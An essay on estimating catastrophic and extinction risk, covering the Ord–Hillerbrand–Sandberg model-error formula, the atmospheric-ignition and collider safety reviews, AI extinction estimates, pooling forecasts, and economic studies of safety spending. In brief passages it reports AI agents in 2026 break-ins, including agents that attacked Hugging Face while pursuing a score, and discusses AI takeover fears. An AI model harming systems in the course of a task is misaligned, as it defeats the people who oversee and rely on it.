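Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that development is unlikely to follow such a rigid timetable. If science can sometimes arise early, then in a dangerous world nearly all scientists will live early in their species' history, because disaster will have wiped out the slower species before they developed science. For example, if extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science took a million years on average, the few species that developed science would typically have only about 1,000 years behind them. A long record of survival is therefore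 still evidence of low risk. In the simplest version of their model, correcting for this bias less than doubles the bounds. There is some archaeological support for their answer, since people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

### A formula for model error

Every number so far rests on an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about it is sound. Then

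P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, one in a thousand arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if this one is flawed is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

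The rate of flaws may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about heat from radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another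 processed them as metric.

The hardest input to estimate is P(X given not A), the probability of X if the argument fails. A flaw in the proof that a bridge is safe does not mean that the bridge will fall. If the argument fails, a person has to fall back on what they would have believed without it. A base rate is one way to estimate that, so reference classes matter even to people who prefer detailed arguments.

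One objection is that the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that if no mechanism links the two, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, a report that puts the risk at one in a billion still implies a risk of about one in ten million.

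### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, at a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, and if the bomb's heat started enough of these reactions, they might spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory that built the bomb, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes Bethe's own account.

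Emil Konopinski and two colleagues produced a fuller analysis in a 1946 report. They found that burning air would always lose more energy as radiation than it gained from the reactions, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They still noted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

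The best-known number in this story comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton said he had approved the test because the odds of disaster were slightly below a fixed limit. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives that limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Kent, a physicist, found nothing in the analysis that would yield either figure. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

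Bethe said that at the first test he was completely certain the air would not ignite. The argument that it would not had a margin of safety, so a moderate error would not have overturned it. That margin is a good reason for a low P(not A), and a much better one than Compton's number. Weapons physicists at the same laboratory did miss an important reaction nine years later, at Castle Bravo, but their prediction there was a best guess at the size of the explosion, so any omission would make it wrong.

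### The collider reviews

Physicists faced similar questions in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island started up. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the disputes, describes the two main fears: that the collider would create a black hole, and that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert the matter around it until it had consumed the Earth.

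The standard reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza and colleagues argued that theory alone ruled out the danger. They also used the Moon's survival of such collisions to derive upper bounds on the risk, the weakest of which was 1 in 10,000 over the machine's ten-year life. They first said this left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent pointed out how strange it was when the loss would be the whole Earth.

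A second team, Dar and colleagues, put the risk below 2 in 100 million over ten years and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were equal to that upper bound, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years would be one, which means about a 63% chance of at least one, though the true risk may well have been zero. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was supposed to establish.

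The argument had a gap, again because of the problem of survivors. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, five years after RHIC began running. They proposed a correction based on when the Earth formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they derived a risk from colliders of less than one in a trillion a year.

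Kent then argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction was also flawed. If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, he wrote, a planet's chance of surviving any given number of years does not depend on when it formed, so we can learn nothing from the Earth's late formation.

The review for the much larger Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was better built. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. They also dealt with an important difference: cosmic rays would produce fast black holes, which might fly straight through the Earth, while the LHC might produce slow ones that stayed. Their argument has several layers:

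- Any tiny black hole should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but no experiment has yet detected.
- If black holes did not evaporate, they should carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would already have stopped billions of them, without visible harm.
- If black holes were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have stopped them, and those stars still exist.

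Ord and colleagues approve of this structure because each layer covers cases where the one before it fails. Three independent arguments that each had a 1% chance of failing would all fail only one time in a million. But these three rely on much of the same physics, so a single mistake could weaken more than one of them. Ord and colleagues conclude that the review should not be treated as final.

Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the review, went further in a talk and put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That may be reasonable as a value for P(X given A), but not as an overall probability. Even if the chance of a serious flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times his figure. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that can't show which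 number was right, because harmless operation was almost certain under either one.

### Claims that AI extinction is impossible or certain

The collider reviews could draw on well-tested physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how superhuman AI would behave, so the chance that an argument about it contains a serious flaw is much higher than one in a thousand. Suppose, generously, that an argument about AI has a 90% chance of being sound. The table below uses Freitas-Groff's two averages, 0.03% and 4%, for the risk if the argument is unsound.

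| What the argument concludes | Overall risk if the fallback is 0.03% | Overall risk if the fallback is 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction is impossible | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 99.99% | 90.0% | 90.4% |

A person who is persuaded that AI cannot kill everyone should not put the risk at zero. With a fallback estimate of 4%, they could go below one in a million only if their argument had less than a 1-in-40,000 chance of being flawed. With a fallback of 0.03%, a 1-in-300 chance would be low enough. A sceptic can therefore defend a tiny number by showing that the argument is very unlikely to be flawed or by arguing for a low fallback, and the second is usually more promising. Several independent reasons for thinking humanity is safe would also help, as with the LHC. The RAND researchers' failure to find a conclusive route to extinction does not justify an estimate of zero,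 because they did not claim that extinction was impossible.

The same formula also lowers estimates that are close to 100%. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves a 1-in-10,000 chance that humanity survives. Even if his argument, when sound, made extinction certain, he could reach 99.99% with a fallback of 4% only if the chance of a flaw in the argument were below about 1 in 9,600. He could answer that other arguments also point to disaster, which would raise the fallback. But even with a fallback of 50%, he would need to be 99.98% sure of the main argument, and arguments about technologies that don't exist yet hardly ever deserve that much confidence.

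Mid-range estimates barely change, at least in this table. Carlsmith's 5% could still be badly wrong, but the mere possibility of a mistake doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low. The AI debate is therefore rather different from the one about colliders. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". It also argues that rough and contested expert judgements are normal in risk management, and that decision-makers have to use them when doing nothing is itself a choice.

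Ord and colleagues suggest some ways to make a flaw less likely. Independent teams can repeat the work, or one group can try to show that the danger is real while another tries to assess it neutrally. An estimate that also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents can be checked against them. Carlsmith's argument predicts such accidents to some extent, and the break-ins of 2026 have already partly tested it.

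## Combining estimates that disagree

Surveys, tournaments, chains of premises and base rates produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, even when people answer the same question. A government could average the estimates, keep the whole range, or set them all aside, as two Princeton computer scientists recommend.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, owes its citizens an explanation of the probabilities it uses. If it stops companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because of a 10% risk of extinction, it has to explain where the 10% came from. They consider counting past cases, calculating from a theory, and relying on a forecaster's judgement, and think that none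 of these can justify a figure for AI.

An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Estimates of AI risk depend almost entirely on the choice of comparison, and Freitas-Groff's range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 as that choice changes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

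Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of the risk from AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't address whether people could control it.

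That leaves forecasters to rely on their judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to read off the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the participants' written reasons were ordinary speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

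Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record can show whose judgement to trust. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, some likely and some not, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher on a common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

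That conclusion is too strong. The number is so large because the two people answer different questions, most of them about events that are not rare. A test using only rare events would work much faster. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events expects about five of them to happen. If the 1% is right, there is less than a 1% chance that none will, so seeing none would be strong evidence that the estimates were too high. But doing well on this test would not show that a person can judge the risk of human extinction, so the broader objection still holds.

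Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. They developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, and warns against drastic interventions. Their most recent long essay on safety, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), discusses the break-ins of 2026. It offers "a middle ground" between security specialists and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

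### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities can be useful for policy even when an event is rare or unique. One benefit is accountability, since stated probabilities let people check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test scores and economic effects, but they object to forecasts of extinction.

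A stronger reply is that people who decline to state a probability still rely on one. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would halve the risk of a loss that the government values at $1 trillion. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2%. A government that accepts those figures and still rejects the rule is acting as though the risk is below 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the other figures are just as uncertain, and that some policies are worth having at any level of risk. But a pause in AI development would be a serious mistake if the risk is tiny and could be well worth it if the risk is large, so anyone with an opinion about a pause is relying on at least a rough probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also a judgement about an event without precedent.

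A rough probability is often enough to make a decision. Someone who can't choose between 1% and 10% can still reject one in a billion and 99.99%, because either extreme would require near-certainty that an argument contains no mistake. Both 1% and 10% are above 0.2%, so they can support the safety rule without choosing between them.

Governments also rely on expert judgement when intelligence analysts assess whether a hostile state will attack. Those analysts have past wars to learn from, so AI is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. But developers who build something that might kill other people are also imposing on them, and the developers' belief that it is safe is just as contested. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, similarly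 rejects setting some dangers aside as "speculative".

Even if people agree on a probability, policymakers still need to know how much a policy would change the risk, as a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out. For asteroids, they can use the risk if nobody acts as a baseline. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A person's p(doom) therefore can't show whether a policy is worthwhile unless they also estimate the risk with that policy in place.

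### The public argument

After Hubinger's post in September 2026, a wider audience took up the same dispute. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called his 10% estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". She misstated his deadline as 2030, but she is right that nobody measured the 10%. She prefers to look at harms that have already happened, and cites a database of more than 1,600 AI incidents. Those harms matter in their own right, but they can't settle the question of extinction because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, they involve existing technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

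Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, asked AI company staff to describe the danger without numbers, because the public hears a specialist's percentage as an expert measurement. To show that people interpret the same number very differently, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But words can be even less clear. If Khan had not given a number, nobody would have known what she meant by optimism.

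Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, questions whether AI specialists are the right people to ask. Benthall treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the immediate hazard is the virus. Virologists can judge better than AI researchers whether such a virus is possible, and if it is, someone might eventually make it without AI. Benthall therefore wants more investment in public health, and liability rules that discourage people from making such viruses, with or without AI.

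That is a good reason to consult other fields, as the RAND researchers did. AI still matters, because a delay of some years would give people time to prepare defences, and AI could increase the number of people able to make the virus. To address the fear that AI itself will take control, Benthall suggests studying how resilient societies are and whether people could cut off the energy and components that AI needs.

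In *The problem with P(doom)*, published in October, Harford (2026) asked what the forecasts are for. A computer company once carefully forecast world demand for computing power without seriously considering whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. Even a correct forecast would not have helped the company decide what to build. Harford sees more promise in a project that uses AI forecasters to predict AI disasters of many sizes, because people can check the forecasts for smaller ones. The project puts the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

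### Three ways to pool estimates

Shendruk also objects that combining experts' answers only turns many baseless numbers into one. Whether that is fair depends partly on how one combines them. Suppose three people estimate the probability of the same outcome by the same date at 0.4%, 3% and 25%. (These figures are invented.)

The **arithmetic mean** of 0.4%, 3% and 25% is about 9.5%, and the **median** is 3%. The **geometric mean of odds** uses the odds against the event, which are 249 to 1, about 32.3 to 1, and 3 to 1. Multiplying 249, 32.3 and 3 gives roughly 24,150, and the cube root of that is 28.9. Odds of 28.9 to 1 against correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ 29.9, or about 3.3%.

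Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities avoids an inconsistency. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is 3.1% for extinction and 89.8% for survival, which add up to 92.9% instead of 100%.

The results respond very differently when one person changes their answer:

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4%, 3%, 25% | 9.5% | 3% | 3.3% |
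| 0.4%, 3%, 50% | 17.8% | 3% | 4.8% |
| 0.0004%, 3%, 25% | 9.3% | 3% | 0.34% |
| 0%, 3%, 25% | 9.3% | 3% | 0% |

Taking the arithmetic mean of estimates, such as those in the survey of AI researchers, suits someone who thinks each person is equally likely to be right. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude, and stresses that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not to be below 3%. Even if that is true, acting on the low figure may still be unsafe. If three boxes have a 0.4%, 3% and 25% chance of containing a bomb, someone who opens one at random has a 9.5% chance of finding a bomb, even though two of the boxes are fairly safe.

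The median suits a large survey in which some people may answer carelessly or exaggerate. But it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority disagrees. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense when people have seen the same evidence and their answers scatter around a common value. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who have read the same material, and the geometric mean of odds is the equal-weight version of that method. One advantage is that the result is the same whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. If the evidence is twice as likely when extinction is coming as when it isn't, it doubles everyone's odds, and the pooled probability rises from 3.3% to 6.5% either way. With an arithmetic mean, updating first gives 15.5% and pooling first gives 17.3%. These two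 results would match only if people who had expected the evidence more strongly received more weight.

When experts have separate evidence, none of these averages is appropriate. Lohn works through a case in which one of two independent experts says 15% and the other says 20%, with no allowance for ignorance, and the combined estimate is 4.2%. It is lower than both because the calculation assumes a starting probability of 50%, so each expert's estimate counts as evidence against a catastrophe. If both had started from 5%, the same estimates would be evidence for a catastrophe, and combining them would give about 46%. The method therefore requires knowing what the experts believed before they saw their evidence, which is seldom possible with AI risk. Most of them have also seen the same arguments, so their evidence is not really separate.

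Shendruk's objection is correct to the extent that people share their mistakes. Pooling cancels errors that people make independently, but asking more people won't help if they all rely on the same flawed argument. The sceptics and the worried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study hardly converged, so their disagreement looks more like a difference in worldview than random error. That favours an arithmetic mean weighted by how plausible each view is. Giving the three invented estimates weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, from lowest to highest, produces 3.6% instead of 9.5%.

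### Keeping a range

A pooled figure doesn't show how much people disagree. **Imprecise probability** represents an opinion as a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.4% to 25%, without treating any of them as more likely than the others. Someone with that range for an ordinary event would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, would sell one for $25 or more, and would do neither at prices in between.

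New evidence updates every probability in the range. If it doubles the odds, the range becomes 0.8% to 40%. But a person who starts with "anywhere from 0% to 100%" can never narrow the range this way, because no evidence moves a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

Lohn proposes a related method that separates evidence from ignorance. His example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The evidence supports at least a 1/6 chance of rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides that have been seen has a star.

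The same distinction can show why experts disagree about AI. An expert can divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the evidence for it by the total evidence for and against, leaving out ignorance.

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
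| 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

The last two people see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, yet their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree only about how strong the case *against* it is, so they should discuss that. The first two people give the same probability, but the second knows almost nothing, and a small amount of new evidence could completely change that person's answer. Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Lohn acknowledges that the answers would still be subjective. Different rules for combining them can also give strange results.

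A range of estimates is enough to make a decision when every probability in it supports the same choice. If the range is 0.4% to 25%, a measure worth taking at any risk above 0.2% is worth taking whichever estimate is right. If the measure is worth taking only above 5%, the range alone isn't enough to decide.

### Weighing arguments instead of experts

The mathematician and Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers took a different approach from averaging experts. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes moving away from a sceptical view he had not examined closely. He had worried more about climate change and partly avoided reading about AI because he feared it would force moral responsibilities on him. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and left mathematical research for AI safety, asked him to join an advisory panel. Gowers agreed because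 he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

Gowers thinks of a debate as having layers. The bottom layer is the objections that occur to people at once, the next is the standard answers to them, then come the replies to those answers, and so on. He realised that nearly all his own objections were from the bottom layer. In January 2025 his main one was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. The usual answer is that an AI needs only a tendency to choose actions that lead to a particular result, not desires in the human sense. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a score in this way, whether or not they wanted anything. A sceptic might reply that they were still pursuing the task they had been given, which is very different from trying to take over the world, and that reply needs an answer too.

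Gowers knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him, and took this as a reason to study their arguments. He says he is far too uncertain to try to persuade readers of a particular view. His approach avoids one problem with pooling estimates, which is that an average counts the same argument ten times if ten experts repeat it.

Its own weakness is that the result depends on what a person reads. A mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave Gowers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. Gowers finished it within 24 hours and found it better than he expected. Someone following his example should look just as hard for the best replies to the book.

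## When a low probability justifies large spending

Gowers did not know how worried to be, but he wrote that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

He was comparing expected losses. The **expected loss** from a risk is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 82 million lives. Lowering the chance from 1% to 0.9% reduces that loss by 8.2 million. The 0.1 has to mean percentage points, since removing a thousandth of a 1% risk would reduce the expected loss by only 82,000. The 8.2 million is an average over all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the most likely outcome, everyone survives with or without the mathematicians.

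Governments compare lives with money using the **value of a statistical life**, which they infer from what people pay for small cuts in risk. If each of 10,000 workers accepts $1,000 less in wages for a job with a 1-in-10,000 lower chance of death, together they give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, cutting the risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to each person, or $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans, about a ninth of what the country produces in a year. The method works only for small changes in risk. Multiplying $10 million by the whole US population gives $3,400 trillion, which nobody could pay because it is more than a hundred times the country's annual output.

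This calculation depends on how much the spending reduces the risk, not on the total risk. Suppose a safety programme costs $100 billion. If the risk of extinction is 50% and the programme would lower it by 0.001 percentage points, the benefit to Americans is $34 billion, which is less than the cost. Lowering a 1% risk by 0.1 percentage points would instead bring a benefit of $3.4 trillion, well above the cost.

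### What the economic studies recommend

Stanford economist Charles Jones uses Covid-19 as a benchmark in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) as people cut back on economic activity. Jones points out that many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person at the usual value of a statistical life, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

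The comparison shows that a rich country will bear a large loss to avoid a fairly small risk of death. It is a weaker guide to budgets because, as Jones acknowledges, nobody chose the 4% as the right price. People also knew that staying at home would lower their risk of infection, while no one knows of anything that works so directly against AI risk.

Jones therefore builds a model in which spending lowers the risk but with diminishing returns. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and money can remove at most half of that. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, spending a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If *G* is the total spent, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

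0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^*G*.

Jones's model places no value on future generations, but the recommended spending is still 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33% it was zero because the risk was very low or the spending achieved too little.

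These recommendations are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. The first three columns below come from the paper, and the last two follow from them, given GDP of $85,000 per person and each row's value of life.

| Case | Spending each year | Fall in risk (points) | Cost per person over ten years | Value per person of the fall in risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 | $134,000 | $33,000 |
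| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.11 | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.07 | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.07 | $61,000 | $7,000 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.22 | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.44 | $251,000 | $132,000 |

In every row, the spending costs more than the lives it saves are worth. This appears to be due to a mismatch of units. The model includes the effect of ten years of spending on the risk, but it compares one year's sacrifice with the value of a whole remaining life.

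Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still thought in January that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $8,500 per person and would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.085 percentage points. With the baseline figures, it would lower the risk by about 0.034 points. To break even, the spending would have to be two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, or the risk two and a half times as high.

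Both are possible. The typical AI researcher gave 5%, though for a broader outcome and with no ten-year limit. In the model, the first billion dollars also does little more good than the thousandth billion, whereas a field that has received little money may still have some cheap and effective projects to fund. Safety spending could therefore still be worthwhile under the corrected arithmetic, but the case for spending hundreds of billions a year depends on how effective that spending would be, which nobody has measured.

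In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, counting only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They use published estimates to put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% over the next decade. That gives each American roughly a 1% chance of dying in one, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

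They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 points. Their calculation goes as follows:

- A catastrophe that kills five billion of the world's nine billion people kills each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
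- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Treating the whole benefit as arriving after ten years, and discounting it at 7% a year, brings it down to $646 billion.

The measures pass. They do so by a factor of more than 20 with the Department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate, and the 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk that Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic.

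The argument's weak point is its assumption that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that are like ours as far as anyone can tell, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This restates the assumption but gives no evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the programme is not worthwhile if the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points.

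About $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion itemised in their budget is for pandemics, including a network to look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, while up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They argue that the pandemic spending would be worth its cost even if it only prevented some pandemics like Covid-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. On the same cautious figures, the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by 1 in 65,000. This is a much easier test than the one Jones's proposal has to meet, and someone with a fairly low estimate of AI risk could think the spending passes it.

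Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to remove the risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk had to remain. But the amount people would pay to remove a danger is an upper limit on sensible spending. How much to spend below that limit depends on how much the money can reduce the risk.

Governments do not spend heavily on reducing extinction risk, despite the stakes. Andrew Leigh, an economist and junior minister in the Australian government, explained why in a May 2026 lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *The economics of human extinction*. He describes survival as a global public good. A country that pays for safer AI also protects every other country, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Developers profit from making their systems more capable, while much of the benefit of making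 them safer goes to other people. And a government that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to show voters.

Leigh's figures for how much to spend rely on a particular estimate of the risk, though his explanation does not. He repeats Jones's 8% of GDP (calling it the baseline, though it is the average of the simulations), so the problem with Jones's costs also affects that part of the lecture.

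### When the worst cases dominate the calculation

So far we have assumed a single catastrophe of known size. But a danger often has many possible outcomes, and the expected loss then depends on how quickly their probability falls as their severity increases.

Suppose disasters come in sizes of 1, 10, 100 and so on, each ten times as bad as the last. If each is also a hundred times less likely than the last, larger disasters add less and less to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, every size adds the same amount, so the expected loss grows without limit as worse disasters are included.

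The economist Martin Weitzman argued that climate change might be a problem of this kind. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a distribution **fat-tailed** if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. The bell curve has thin tails, but people must estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the chance that the true width is greater than the estimate turns the bell curve into Student's *t*-distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. More data makes these tails thinner, but they remain fat with any finite amount of data.

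Weitzman then asks how much people today would give up for one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let *C* be future consumption, with today's level set at 1. In a standard model the answer is proportional to the average value of

*C*^(−η),

where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, a common estimate, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth. With a fat tail, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability of needing it falls, so the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this the "dismal theorem".

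Nobody would pay an infinite amount, so Weitzman makes the amount finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. The amount still rises without limit as the value placed on survival rises. That value determines the minimum. If society would pay 100 times annual consumption to avoid its own destruction, in line with ordinary estimates of the value of a life, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption. If it would pay 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%.

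William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted that extreme outcomes matter, but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he explains why, using the example of a rule about how far from a fault line people may build. As planners take account of rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance usually levels off. The theorem describes a case where it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, then 400, then 1,000, so there is no right distance.

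Nordhaus argues that this happens only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that their tail was too thin unless η is at least 4. But after each of those disasters the rest of the world was still there to trade with and send aid, so past recessions and civil wars can't show how likely it is that everyone loses everything at once.

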